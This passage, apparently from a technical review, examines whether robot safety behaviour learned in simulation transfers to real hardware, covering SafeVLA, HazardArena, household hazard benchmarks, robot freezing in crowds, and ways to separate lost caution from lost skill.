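The total cost across the three tasks was 83.6% lower for SafeVLA than for FLaRe, and the success rate was an average of 3 percentage points higher. Subtracting the costs from the reward was less effective and made the robot worse at two of the tasks.

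SafeVLA also stayed fairly safe on tasks designed to be nearly impossible, with an average cost of 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe. It tended to explore for a while and then stop, whereas FLaRe kept colliding with things.

Most of this gain has little to do with the meaning of objects, as the breakdown by type of hazard makes clear.

| Average cost per episode | FLaRe | SafeVLA |
| --- | --- | --- |
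| Corners | 7.790 | 0.535 |
| Blind spots | 3.730 | 1.090 |
| Fragile objects | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Precarious objects | 0.220 | 0.055 |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.020 | 0.065 |

Corners and blind spots, which are geometric hazards much like those that wheeled robots face, account for about 97% of the reduction. SafeVLA's cost was higher than FLaRe's for dangerous equipment, which of the five categories depends most on recognizing what an object is. If the breakdown comes from the 200 test houses of the object-finding task, as its totals suggest, SafeVLA took 13 unsafe steps in this category and FLaRe took 4. These counts are too small to show that SafeVLA was worse, but they give no sign that the cost limit taught the robot to avoid dangerous objects. Zhang and colleagues write that costs fell in every category, which is true only relative to the starting model, whose dangerous-equipment cost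 was 0.218.

Even this category covers only part of what the microwave example requires. The rule is about touching a listed object, so it would not penalise pouring water near a socket. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints apply uniformly, regardless of the instruction.

SafeVLA also tests its policy in the same simulator with different colours, lighting and materials. FLaRe's cost on the object-finding task was about 11.6 in training, so SafeVLA's limit was about 2.3. The policy's cost was 1.9 in the normal test houses and between 2.5 and 3.2 in the altered ones. That is still far below FLaRe's, but changing only the appearance, and not the physics, put the policy over its limit.

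A later method, *ShieldVLA* (2026), reports 57% lower penalties for unsafe behavior than SafeVLA on average across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, and a success rate 13 percentage points higher. It learns a safety monitor and trains for reward only where the monitor predicts that the robot can stay safe. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, assigns the penalties, so nobody has to label every unsafe step by hand. In principle, this could cover hazards that no engineer has listed, but the model's mistakes would make some penalties wrong.

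### One physical task without a trial count

Zhang and colleagues tested a fine-tuned policy on a single pick-up task, using a real robot with two arms, robotic hands and a depth camera. They report that the robot avoided obstacles effectively, as it had in simulation, and provide videos. They don't report the number of trials, a success rate or a safety cost, or name any hazard in the scene. They also didn't test a policy trained without the limit on the same robot. The *SafeVLA* project page describes encounters with a harpoon, a pitchfork and scattered billiard balls, but these all happened in simulated houses.

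The physical system also processed images differently from the simulated one. The simulated policy worked from ordinary camera images, while on the real robot a separate pretrained model first converted the images into object positions and orientations. This is a sensible way to avoid visual differences between simulation and reality, but it left much of what the policy had learned about interpreting images untested.

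Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety constraints learned in simulation "transfer effectively to the physical world". But in their list of limitations, they say that extensive validation on physical robots is a necessary next step, which fits the evidence better than their conclusion does.

### Staging mock hazards for a real arm

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest physical test of semantic hazards described here. Each hazardous task is paired with safe "twins" that require nearly the same movements. For example, the arm might insert an object into a power socket in the hazardous task and into a harmless slot in a safe twin. If a policy completes the safe twin but not the hazardous task, clumsiness is unlikely to be the reason. This addresses a problem Peng and colleagues found, in which models looked safe mainly because they rarely engaged with the task.

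On a Franka Panda arm, they tested five kinds of task, with two safe instructions and one hazardous instruction for each, and 100 trials per instruction. The props removed the danger but kept the appearance:

- The power strip was disconnected from the mains and carried only a low-voltage sensor to detect contact.
- A soft mannequin took the place of a baby.
- The cigarette was unlit.

A supervisor watched every trial with an emergency stop within reach.

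Researchers tested π0, a widely used vision-language-action model, after two kinds of fine-tuning. One used only demonstrations of safe tasks. The other added an equal number of refusal demonstrations, in which the arm receives a hazardous instruction, approaches the work area and then returns to its starting position.

| Completed on the real arm | Safe demonstrations only: safe / hazardous task | With refusals added: safe / hazardous task |
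| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand an object to a baby | 89% / 82% | 83% / 0% |
| Insert an object into an outlet | 33% / 25% | 33% / 1% |
| Discard a cigarette | 37% / 33% | 55% / 0% |
| Mix cleaning products | 29% / 17% | 31% / 1% |
| Throw away valuables | 42% / 41% | 35% / 0% |
| Average | 46.0% / 39.6% | 47.4% / 0.4% |

Without refusals, the arm completed hazardous tasks almost as often as safe ones. With refusals, it completed 2 of 500 hazardous tasks and did about as well as before on the safe ones.

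This is strong evidence that a robot can learn to refuse, but it is not quite a test of the caution studied elsewhere in this report, because the arm copied examples of stopping and training imposed no penalty. Chen and colleagues don't make clear whether the demonstrations used to train the hardware policy came from the simulator or the real arm. If they came from the real arm, the experiment doesn't test transfer from simulation.

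The completion rate may also make the arm look safer than it was. In simulation, Chen and colleagues also recorded whether the robot reached the point where it was about to cause harm, even if it didn't finish the task. After safe-only training, π0 completed 33% of hazardous tasks but reached that point in 61%. On the real arm, they labelled trials in which the arm started the dangerous movement and then stalled, but they published only completion rates. The robot is taught to refuse by approaching and then turning back, so even one that has learned this perfectly might still carry a knife towards a baby first.

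### Recognising a hazard and acting on it

Several household benchmarks test recognition or planning without a physical robot. The ASIMOV benchmark, from *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), tests whether models can judge if an instruction is desirable in a situation described in text, sometimes with an image. *SafeAgentBench* (2024) tests agents that plan tasks in a simulated home. The agents rarely rejected hazardous tasks, and a better language model improved their plans but hardly changed their awareness of danger. *IS-Bench* (2025), also in a simulator, found that the main bottleneck was noticing the risk. Reasoning about safety made the agents safer, but they completed fewer tasks.

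Newer models are better at noticing hazards. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues showed several models scenes from their test tasks and found that GPT-6, one of the most recent, missed 2.5% of hazards and wrongly refused no tasks. With the same kind of prompt, GPT-4o, a much older model, missed 25% and refused 80% of the tasks it should have accepted. When GPT-4o had to choose from a fixed set of safety functions, such as "avoid above", it missed 7.5% and wrongly refused none.

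A robot can recognize a hazard and still move unsafely. Sosa Guzmán's team built a system in which GPT-4o identifies the hazard, other software locates the objects in 3D, and a conventional controller steers around the dangerous region. The system didn't learn caution in simulation, so it is a useful comparison for policies that did. In simulated tasks where a detour would prevent the harm, it finished safely in 80% of runs with a drawer and a plant, 60% with the coffee and the laptop, and 58% with a dripping steak. Since GPT-4o missed only 7.5% of hazards, many of the failures probably came from locating objects or steering.

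On a real Panda arm, the system made five runs per scene. It finished safely in all five runs with the laptop and four with the steak. Ordinary obstacle avoidance finished safely only once in each of those scenes. The score depends on the cup's path, not on whether anything spills, so the laptop test would work with an empty cup. In the third scene, with a fork and a toaster, the system refused every time and the arm never moved.

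Chen and colleagues also measured recognition and action separately. As a possible safeguard, they gave a vision-language model called Qwen3-VL-32B the instruction and a camera image, and asked whether the robot should proceed. It caught every electrical and fire hazard but none of the cases in which the robot would throw away valuables, and it wrongly flagged a third of the safe fire-related tasks. In simulation, π0 with safe-only training put the object into the outlet in 44% of hazardous trials. Chen and colleagues suggest that training a model to act can suppress or bypass its ability to recognize danger. This is plausible, but they compared two different models. Asking π0's own underlying language model the same questions would test the idea.

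Recognizing a hazard and acting on it may also transfer differently to real robots. A general vision-language model was trained on many real photographs, so a real kitchen may be easier for it than a rendered one. SafeVLA builds on SPOC, which learned to act entirely from rendered houses, so a real kitchen is less familiar to it. No study here measures both recognition and action, in simulation and on hardware, for a policy trained with a safety cost.

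### Why few tests use a physical hazard

| Work | Kind of evidence | Physical trials with a hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASIMOV benchmark | Questions in text and images | None |
| *SafeAgentBench* | Planning in a simulated home | None |
| *IS-Bench* | Interaction in a simulated home | None |
| *ShieldVLA* | Five benchmarks | None in its headline results |
| Zhang and colleagues, SafeVLA | 543 simulated test tasks, one physical task | Number of trials and hazards not given |
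| Sosa Guzmán and colleagues | Images, simulation and a real arm | 5 runs in each of 3 scenes, one of them refused before moving |
| Chen and colleagues, HazardArena | Images, simulation and a real arm | 500 per version of the policy, with props |

Fire, live current, blades and hot liquids can injure people and destroy equipment, and a fair test also has to run the policy that hasn't learned caution. If the power strip had been live, Chen and colleagues' arm would have pushed an object into a powered socket in 25 of 100 trials.

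Safe props can stand in for some hazards better than others. A policy that relies on cameras can't tell whether a power strip is live, so unplugging it for a test doesn't change the policy's decision. Other props remove some of the information or difficulty that makes the real task dangerous. A mannequin doesn't reach for the knife, a cold stove doesn't glow, and an empty pan doesn't have to be carried level.

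The number of possible hazards is another obstacle. A home with 100 objects has 9,900 ordered pairs, since putting a fork in a toaster is different from putting a toaster on a fork. At 100 trials per pair and two minutes per trial, testing them all would take nearly four years without a break and cover only one action in one room. HazardArena defines 51 scenarios and tests five kinds of task on hardware.

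### What simulated gains can predict

HazardArena allows a rough check of the simulator because it reports both simulated and physical results for π0. With safe-only training, the policy completed 36% of safe tasks and 33% of hazardous ones in simulation, compared with 46% and 40% on the arm. Adding refusals reduced the hazardous figure to 4% in simulation and 0.4% on the arm. The simulator predicted both the problem and the direction of the improvement, but it was much less reliable for individual tasks. The hazardous completion rate for the outlet task was 44% in simulation and 25% on the arm, and for the baby task it was 67% and 82%.

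SafeVLA's gains in simulation are reasonable grounds to expect that a real robot trained with it would bump into less than one trained with FLaRe, provided the robot sees obstacles as well as it did in simulation. They don't predict how many collisions it would have. Collision counts in simulated homes depend partly on whether the simulator lets a robot slide along walls. SafeVLA's costs also don't measure severity, because brushing a gas canister and knocking it over both count as 1.

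Some household hazards are missing from the simulations. IS-Bench models only the changes the agent causes, so a toddler can't wander in and a pan can't boil over while the robot is busy elsewhere.

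## Robots that become too cautious after transfer

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the *freezing robot problem*. Once a crowd of moving people is dense enough, the robot's path-planning software rates every way forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary detours, although a usable path typically exists.

### Why better prediction does not unfreeze a robot

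A simple planner predicts where each person will walk and looks for a path that avoids them all. It knows roughly where each person is now, but its uncertainty grows the further ahead it predicts. In a crowd, the areas where people might be soon merge and block the robot's way. Trautman (2013) explains in his doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, why more precise prediction isn't enough to solve this problem.

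A robot will freeze in a dense enough crowd even if its planner predicts everyone's path exactly. Each extra person's path takes up some of the room, so the robot's best remaining path gets worse as the crowd grows, until there is none. Uncertainty about those paths only enlarges the blocked area. When people walk shoulder to shoulder down a corridor, the planner finds no gap, even if they would gladly step aside for the robot.

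The mistake is to assume that people will follow the same paths whatever the robot does. Trautman instead predicts all the paths together, including the robot's. He multiplies the separate predictions by a factor for each pair of walkers at each time step:

1 − α × e^(−d²/2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h sets how much room they need and α how strongly they avoid each other. With invented values of α = 0.99 and h = 0.5 metres, the factor is 0.17 at 30 centimetres, 0.87 at 1 metre and almost 1 at 2 metres. Futures in which two walkers nearly collide become unlikely, and the most probable ones have both sides giving way a little. The robot follows its own part of the most probable joint future. If someone doesn't give way, each new observation makes it less likely that they will, and the robot goes around them.

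### A perfect safety record in a cafeteria

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A wheeled Pioneer robot had to cross 6 metres of floor among people who were not following a script, and the researchers collected 488 runs. They counted a run as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was trying to avoid a collision. An operator then stopped the robot.

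| Controller | Unsafe runs | Behaviour in dense crowds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicts each person separately | 80 of 126 | Crept along the walls |
| Predicts joint avoidance | 25 of 89 | Moved into the crowd |
| Joint avoidance, plus people's likely destinations | 21 of 108 | Moved into the crowd |
| Reactive planner | None | Stopped |
| Human with a remote control | None in 85 | Got through, with difficulty |

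The reactive planner could only drive straight ahead, at up to 0.3 metres per second, and slowed whenever it predicted a collision. When there was more than about one person per 2 square metres, it stopped and waited for the crowd to thin. Judged by unsafe runs alone, it was the best of the autonomous systems. The planner in the first row also had trouble finding a path, but because it could steer, it tried to squeeze past along the walls and had the worst safety record. Freezing can therefore lead to a very good or very bad safety score, depending on what else the robot can do.

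People can only make room for a robot they notice. Diners hardly noticed the first version of the Pioneer unless the crowd was sparse, so the researchers gave it a body about the size of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. The operator who walked nearby probably influenced the crowd too.

Learned policies can freeze for the same reason as these planners, none of which learned its caution in simulation. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey, describes learned planners that stop because most nearby actions look risky. Some remedies change the reward, and others detect likely trouble spots before the robot enters them. Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) took the second approach in *Frozone*, combining a learned collision-avoidance policy with a rule that steers around areas where pedestrians are about to hem the robot in. They tested it in simulation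 and on real robots, and report over 80% less freezing in challenging scenarios. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, used a learned policy to get a stuck robot moving again.

### A penalty that makes standing still the best choice

A policy can become too cautious for at least three reasons: the penalty is too high, the randomization is too wide, or real sensor readings make free space look dangerous. The first two arise in training and should already be measurable in simulation, while the sensor problem begins at transfer.

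The effect of a high penalty is simple to calculate. Suppose a robot earns G points for reaching its goal, loses P points for a collision and gets nothing for standing still. If the chance of a collision on the way is p, setting off is worth

(1 − p)G − pP

which is negative whenever p is above G/(G + P). With G at 10 and P at 10, the robot should set off unless a collision is more likely than not. With P at 990, it should stay put if the chance is above 1%. An untrained robot collides far more often than that, so it may learn to stand still before it learns to steer. The heaviest fixed penalty in Tan and colleagues' drone simulations may have had this effect, since the drone seldom reached its goal.

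Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, designed a reward to avoid excessive caution in simulated crowds. They penalised the robot for entering people's personal space, but reduced the penalty as more people gathered nearby so that it would not outweigh the reward for progress. They trained the robot with 11 to 16 people in an area 3 metres square and tested it with up to 21. It reached its goal in over 99% of runs, but in only 86% without a collision. A standard geometric planner stayed safe but froze far more often. Earlier learned methods mostly collided, so learned policies do not necessarily become too cautious in unfamiliar crowds.

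### Randomization that only slow behaviour survives

Domain randomization can make a policy too cautious because the policy often can't identify which of its training conditions it is in. A robot that must be able to stop within 1 metre can travel at up to 3.4 metres per second on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6. If training varies friction between 0.4 and 0.8 and heavily penalises overrunning, the policy has to allow for the most slippery floor, which limits the robot to 2.8 metres per second. If the range extends down to 0.1, the limit falls to 1.4 metres per second, less than half the speed the robot could safely reach on the floor with a coefficient of 0.6.

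In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) measured how randomization affected the speed of Laikago, a four-legged robot. A trotting policy trained with randomized mass, inertia, motor stiffness and delay had a top speed of 0.9 metres per second, compared with 1.1 for one trained without randomization. Each policy's top speed was the same in simulation and on the real robot, so the loss of speed came from training, not transfer. The reward did not penalise harm, so this report counts the slower trot as lost skill rather than excess caution, though an observer could easily mistake one for the other.

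The randomization also gave protection that the robot didn't need. Training included delays of up to 20 milliseconds, while the real robot's delay was under 4. For a pacing gait trained without velocity readings, randomization raised the delay the policy could tolerate in simulation from 12 to 38 milliseconds, but halved the extra load it could carry from 18 to 9 kilograms. Both versions of that policy failed on the real robot, often falling sideways, because they lacked velocity readings. When Xie and colleagues randomized only the delay in the trotting policy, its tolerance rose from 17 to 32 milliseconds in simulation and on the robot. They recommend randomizing a parameter only if tests show that it matters.

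More recent work gives similar advice but also shows the danger of too little randomization. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the robot's dynamics as accurately as practical before randomizing the remaining uncertainty. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three randomization ranges for a walking humanoid. The error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.20 metres per second with the chosen range, 0.27 with a wider one and 0.35 with a narrower one. The errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed, so a test of turning alone would have missed the problem.

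### Free space that looks dangerous

False sensor readings can make a policy freeze on hardware even if it moved freely in simulation. Suppose a laser scanner takes 100 distance readings per scan and ten scans per second, and one reading in a thousand is falsely close because of dust or sunlight. If the robot waits for one clear second before it moves, it needs 1,000 good readings, and the chance of that is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. A simulator that only adds a small error to each reading would never produce these false alarms, so training would not teach the policy to ignore them.

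The Go1 that trembled near walls in He and colleagues' tests may be an example of this, because its distance readings were unlike any it had in training. A high collision penalty would make the problem worse. By the formula above, a false reading that raises the apparent risk from 0.5% to 2% should stop a robot trained with P = 990 but not one trained with P = 10.

Real people may also differ from simulated ones. In one set of tests in *HiCrowd* (2026), the pedestrians are programmed to react to the robot. A policy that has learned to rely on this could wait a long time for real people who haven't noticed the robot.

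### Few studies measure hesitation in both places

To separate these causes, researchers need to run the same policy in simulation and on hardware and record timeouts or travel time in both. *A Digital Twin Framework for Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Self-Improvement* (Olayemi, Van and colleagues, 2024) comes close to doing this. A virtual copy of a wheeled Husky A200 robot moves through a simulated version of the robot's surroundings, and the copy's commands drive the real robot. If the copy gets into difficulty, the real robot stops while the policy retrains in simulation, with a person steering the first few steps.

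| Simulated tests | Success | Collision | Timeout | Average travel time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard policy | 65% | 25% | 10% | 17 s |
| Retraining, no human help | 70% | 20% | 10% | 14 s |
| Retraining with human help | 85% | 10% | 5% | 10 s |

Collisions and timeouts both fell, so the robot did not become safer by hesitating more. But Olayemi and colleagues give these rates only for simulation. For the real Husky, they show paths from two layouts and say that the results closely match the simulated ones. They also write that human help shortened retraining by three minutes. The average travel times are all 17 seconds or less, so they probably leave out the pauses when the robot stands still to retrain, which would delay anyone waiting for it to clear a doorway.

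The 500 real trials of the Clearpath Jackal are better evidence, because the robot's success rate fell on hardware while its safety rate did not. Extra hesitation could explain this, but so could the robot getting lost.

### When pessimism costs nothing

Extra caution does not always make a robot worse at its job. Suppose a robot has 60 seconds to travel 20 metres, and collisions are more common in reality than in simulation, especially at high speeds.

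| Speed (invented figures) | Trip time | Success in simulation | Success on hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 m/s | 10 s | 95% | 65% |
| 1 m/s | 20 s | 98% | 88% |
| 0.5 m/s | 40 s | 99% | 97% |
| 0.25 m/s | 80 s | 0% | 0% |

A policy rewarded for quick trips might settle on 2 metres per second, because the extra speed lowers its simulated success rate by only a few points. A pessimistic penalty that slows it to 0.5 metres per second seems to waste time in simulation but raises its real success rate by 32 points. Below about 0.33 metres per second, though, the robot can't cover 20 metres in 60 seconds, so every trip fails. Pessimism therefore helps when the simulator has made a policy overconfident and the task leaves time to spare. It also helps when the same mistake causes both harm and failure. For example, As and colleagues' race car did better when it drove slower because it stopped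 overshooting its goal.

Slowing down can also cause failure directly. *FreeSpeed* (2026), which changes the speed of robot policies without retraining them, includes four tasks on a real robot. As the commanded speed dropped, success fell further with other methods of slowing the robot than with FreeSpeed, and the gap reached 35 percentage points at a fifth of normal speed. A policy that learned a movement at one speed may not handle its timing at another. Pessimism also doesn't make up for missing skill. The RAMU policies on the Go1, which gave extra weight to bad outcomes, mostly fell over.

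### Counting the robots that do nothing

A robot that never moves has zero collisions per trial and an undefined collision rate per metre. Evaluators therefore also need to count timeouts, which *TASC* (2026) calls "the standard proxy for freezing". In its simulations, a robot has 20 seconds to cross a crowd, and each run ends in success, a collision with a person, a collision with a wall or a timeout.

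The way runs are counted can also make freezing look rarer than it is. *TASC* scores only the first run in each of 10,000 simulated worlds and lets each finish. Suppose a test instead lasted 20 seconds and restarted the robot after every crash. If half of all runs crashed after 5 seconds and the other half froze until a 20-second time limit, the test would end before any run that began after a crash could time out. Each world would record an average of 0.94 crashes and 0.5 timeouts, so freezing would seem to account for 35% of runs instead of the true 50%.

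Timeouts also depend on the time limit. *HiCrowd* allows three times as long as a straight-line trip would take, and reports the share of time steps in which the robot's speed is zero. This share can reveal a robot that stops often but still arrives in time, but not one that keeps moving without getting anywhere, such as by driving back and forth in front of a crowd.

Distance completed shows how far a stuck robot got. In a physical test in *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026), a robot that always took the shortest path halted near groups of people and abandoned its route. It covered 15.3 of 21.5 planned metres in one setting and 6.3 of 19.2 in the other, while a planner that took account of people's movements completed both routes. *FreeSpeed* multiplies the success rate by speed relative to normal. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time at 0.3 times normal speed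 scores 0.29, compared with 0.90 for one that succeeds 90% of the time at full speed. But a robot that runs at double speed and fails half the time would score higher still, at 1.0, so the success rate and speed are still needed separately.

None of these measures shows whether the robot was right to stop. Waiting for a child to run across a corridor is good behaviour, but it adds to the time spent at zero speed just as freezing does. In the remote-controlled cafeteria runs, six people drove the same robot through the same lunchtime crowds and got through at densities where the reactive planner stood still, so there was usually a safe way forward that the planner didn't take.

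## Separating lost caution from lost skill

A collision can be as hard to interpret as an unexplained stop. If a wheeled robot that seldom touched anything in simulation scrapes a wall in a real corridor, it may no longer be keeping its distance from walls. Or it may have steered away at the right moment, as it did in simulation, and hit the wall because a wheel slipped. The collision count is the same in both cases, but the first calls for a different penalty or better sensing, and the second for a better model of the floor.

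### Two policies, each tested twice

To tell these faults apart, researchers need a second policy that never learned caution. They train both policies in the same simulator, with the same task reward, randomization and amount of practice, and penalise harm for only one of them. Both policies then run the same course in simulation and on the physical robot. The violation rates from these four tests give two quantities:

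benefit of caution = violation rate of the task-only policy − violation rate of the cautious policy

retained caution = benefit on hardware ÷ benefit in simulation

Any of the violation rates described earlier works, as long as all four tests use the same one. The subtraction also removes any harm avoidance that the task reward alone teaches, such as not driving head-on into a wall.

The invented figures below are for a delivery robot crossing a room full of furniture. In one case, the real robot has worn tyres. In the other, its tyres are fine, but real furniture looks different from simulated furniture, and the robot often comes closer to it than it did in training.

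| Invented figures | Simulation | Real robot, worn tyres | Real robot, unfamiliar furniture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious policy reaches goal | 95% | 70% | 94% |
| Task-only policy reaches goal | 96% | 71% | 95% |
| Cautious policy hits something | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Task-only policy hits something | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Benefit of caution | 40 points | 40 points | 20 points |
| Retained caution | | 100% | 50% |

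With worn tyres, both policies lose control more often, and each collides on 20 more trips per 100. The penalty still prevents 40 collisions per 100 trips, so the cautious policy has lost skill but not caution. With unfamiliar furniture, both policies still reach the goal, and only the cautious one collides more often. The penalty now prevents 20 collisions per 100 trips, so half the caution is gone. Someone who tested only the cautious policy would see its collision rate rise from 10% to 30% in both cases. A drop in success would hint at worn tyres, but success could also drop because the robot had become too timid to finish its trips.

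Subtracting the rates assumes that lost skill adds the same number of collisions to both policies, but it might multiply them instead. If worn tyres made every collision 1.4 times as likely, the rates would be 14% and 70%, the benefit would be 56 points, and retained caution would be measured at 140% for a robot no more careful than before. Comparing ratios would avoid this error, since the cautious policy has a fifth as many collisions as the other policy both in simulation and on the physical robot, but it would mislead if lost skill adds collisions. Publishing all four rates lets readers make both comparisons.

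### Encounters, speed and completion

A robot that has lost skill may meet fewer hazards. Suppose a simulated robot passes five pillars per trip and makes an average of 0.5 contacts per trip, or 0.1 per pillar. The real robot gets stuck early, passes only two pillars per trip and makes 0.4 contacts per trip, or 0.2 per pillar. Contacts per trip have fallen, but contacts per pillar have doubled.

*NavWAM* (2026) tested three navigation methods on a real robot, running each from the same 24 starting points and giving the robot a photograph of its destination. The paper labelled each failed run as either drift, in which the robot left the photographed scene and stopped or wandered elsewhere, or a collision, which included safety stops by the operator.

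| 24 runs per method | Drifted | Collided | Reached goal | Collisions among runs that did not drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NWM | 13 | 7 | 4 | 7 of 11 |
| OmniVLA | 3 | 7 | 14 | 7 of 21 |
| NavWAM | 3 | 2 | 19 | 2 of 21 |

NWM and OmniVLA both collided seven times, but more than half of NWM's runs ended in drift, so it probably had fewer chances to collide. Among runs that did not end in drift, NWM's collision rate is nearly twice OmniVLA's. This correction is rough because each failed run is labeled only with its dominant problem, and a robot that drifted may also have touched something.

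A count per encounter needs a fixed definition of an encounter. If it means coming within half a metre of an obstacle, a cautious robot that takes a wide route gets no credit for having fewer encounters. Counting only features that every route must pass, such as a doorway, avoids this problem. Repeated contact also needs a rule. Pham and colleagues merge an unbroken run of contact steps into one collision event, so a simulated robot that pushes against a wall for 20 consecutive steps adds one event and 20 contact steps.

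Speed also complicates the comparison, because a task-only policy often moves faster than a cautious one. Part of the benefit of caution may come from moving more slowly, and a real robot with weak motors may look careful merely because it can't go fast. The ABS simulations on the Go1 allow a comparison at nearly equal speed. With half the usual reward for speed and no safety monitor, the agile policy averaged 2.04 metres per second and collided in 15.5% of runs. With the usual reward and the monitor, it averaged 2.08 metres per second and collided in 5.7%. The monitor therefore lowered the collision rate by about 10 percentage points at nearly equal speed, compared with 16 when both versions had the usual reward.

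A comparison at matched speed leaves out slowing down near obstacles, which may be what the penalty taught. Both figures are useful because the unmatched one measures the total effect of the penalty and the matched one measures whatever the penalty taught besides slowness.

A policy's collision rate can also depend on how often it completes its task. Tan and colleagues trained their simulated drone with CGPO, an existing method that limits the total cost of a flight. With a strict limit, the drone reached its goal in only 10.3% of runs and entered an obstacle in 4.1%. With a loose limit, it reached its goal in 97.7% of runs and entered an obstacle in 92.8%. The strict limit led to about 89 fewer flights with a collision per 100, but the drone may have had little chance to hit anything because it rarely reached its goal. By contrast, the policies trained with the weakest fixed penalty and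 with the adjusted penalty both reached every goal, so a difference in completion can't explain the gap between their collision rates.

### Which tests ran on hardware

Half of the design takes place in simulation, where adding a policy takes only computing time. Physical tests are harder to arrange, especially for a policy that has learned no caution.

| Hardware tests | Cautious policy | Task-only policy | Closest comparison on the real robot |
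| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FORGE, peg and gear | Yes | Yes | Same training without the force penalty |
| Wang and colleagues, TurtleBot4 | Yes, with a laser added | Yes | Ordinary training |
| HazardArena, mock hazards | Yes, from copied refusals | Yes | Fine-tuning on safe tasks only |
| As and colleagues, SPiDR | Yes | No | Domain randomization under the same cost limit |
| Chane-Sane and colleagues, CaT | Yes | No | Variants with the same torque limit |
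| ABS, Go1 | Yes | No | Agile policy without its monitor, still trained with a collision penalty |
| Lee and colleagues, wheeled quadruped | Yes | No | Ordinary penalties for the same quantities |
| Tan and colleagues, drone | Yes | No | None |
| ContactRL, handovers | Yes, with a speed shield | No | None |
| SafeVLA, household pick-up | Yes, trials not counted | No | None |

SPiDR comes closest to separating caution from skill, because it reports reward and cost for two methods both in simulation and on hardware. On the Go1, reward fell by about the same amount for both methods, but only ordinary domain randomization exceeded the cost limit. Every policy received the same sequence of commands, so neither method could look safer because it had an easier task. Worse walking, at least as measured by the reward, therefore doesn't explain the difference in cost. The race car result is harder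 to interpret, because overshooting the goal lowers the reward and can also make the car hit a tyre.

The policy trained with ordinary domain randomization had the same cost limit and met it in simulation, so it had learned some caution and is not a task-only baseline. The experiment therefore measures what the penalty on disagreement between simulators added to the cost limit. Measuring the effect of the limit itself would require a policy trained without one.

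The missing policy matters because breaking a limit is not the same as losing caution. Suppose the limit is 10, and the domain-randomized policy has a cost of 9 in simulation and 30 on the robot. Two invented task-only policies give opposite interpretations:

| Invented task-only policy | Cost in simulation | Cost on the robot | Benefit in simulation | Benefit on the robot | Retained caution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
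| Also much worse on the robot | 60 | 80 | 51 | 50 | 98% |
| Safer on the robot | 60 | 35 | 51 | 5 | 10% |

If the task-only cost rises to 80, the domain-randomized policy has kept nearly all its caution and exceeded its limit threefold because the real world was more dangerous than the simulator. If the task-only cost falls to 35, the policy has lost most of its caution. The hardware results from As and colleagues are consistent with either explanation.

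CaT lacks more of the design, with no task-only policy on Solo-12's obstacle course and no simulated violation rates for that course. An engineer could easily build the missing policy by setting the termination probability for torque to zero and leaving everything else unchanged. Removing all the safety limits would make a worse baseline, because Chane-Sane and colleagues limited joint speed, joint acceleration and sudden changes in command partly so that smooth movements would transfer well to the real robot. A policy without those limits might fall more often, and a gain in skill would then be wrongly attributed to caution.

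Running even the simple version on Solo-12 could damage its motors, which the torque limit exists to protect. Software could cap the torque that reaches the motors and record the torque the policy commanded. But the cap would change how the robot moves, as it did for the running robot Hound, so the recorded commands would come from a robot whose motion the cap had already altered.

The drone tests did not have this problem. Tan's task objective covers only how well the drone follows its commanded velocity and how smoothly it flies, so setting the weight λ on the obstacle cost to zero would give an exact task-only policy. Because the cylinders were virtual, the team could have removed the objects that stood in for them and let the task-only drone fly through the empty space.

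FORGE has the cleanest paired comparison on hardware, but calculating retained caution would also require the forces from the same comparison in simulation. Those forces depend on the contact stiffness set in the simulator, so the ratio would partly reflect the engineer's choice of stiffness.

Three studies do report enough numbers to calculate a ratio, though none of the results is a trustworthy measure of retained caution.

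| Added safeguard | Benefit in simulation | Benefit on hardware | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TurtleBot4, full collision-aware method | 7 points | 80 points | 11.4 |
| ABS, monitor and recovery policy | 16 points | 20 points | 1.25 |
| HazardArena, refusal demonstrations | 29 points | 39 points | about 1.35 |

All three are above 1, but there are more likely explanations than that the robots became more cautious on hardware. The TurtleBot4 had a laser that the simulated robot didn't, and its score mixes collisions with failed searches. Wang and colleagues write that the version with only a collision penalty oscillated near obstacles, while the version with two-stage training but no collision estimate moved more smoothly but still collided. The ABS courses differed between simulation and hardware. Without refusals, the HazardArena arm completed more tasks on average on hardware than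 in simulation, so there were more hazardous completions for refusals to prevent.

### What labels of failure causes add

Another approach is to study each failed run and label its cause. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this because a failure rate alone doesn't show whether to improve the model or its connection to the robot. The paper proposes four broad groups of causes. One group, failures in execution, includes unstable contact, unsafe motion and failure to resume after stopping, so lost skill, lost caution and freezing could all receive the same label.

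Failure labels often describe an event without giving its cause. For *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026), experts watched videos of robots attempting benchmark tasks and sorted the errors into ten categories, including "collision" and "skill failure". If a robot bumped a table because it couldn't steer precisely, the error would probably count as a collision. *Simple-to-Complex Structured Demonstrations for Vision-Language-Action Learning* (2026) divides the failures of a real, low-cost arm into failed grasps and wrong actions, and attributes them mainly to small errors that build up during execution. Neither category records whether the arm caused harm.

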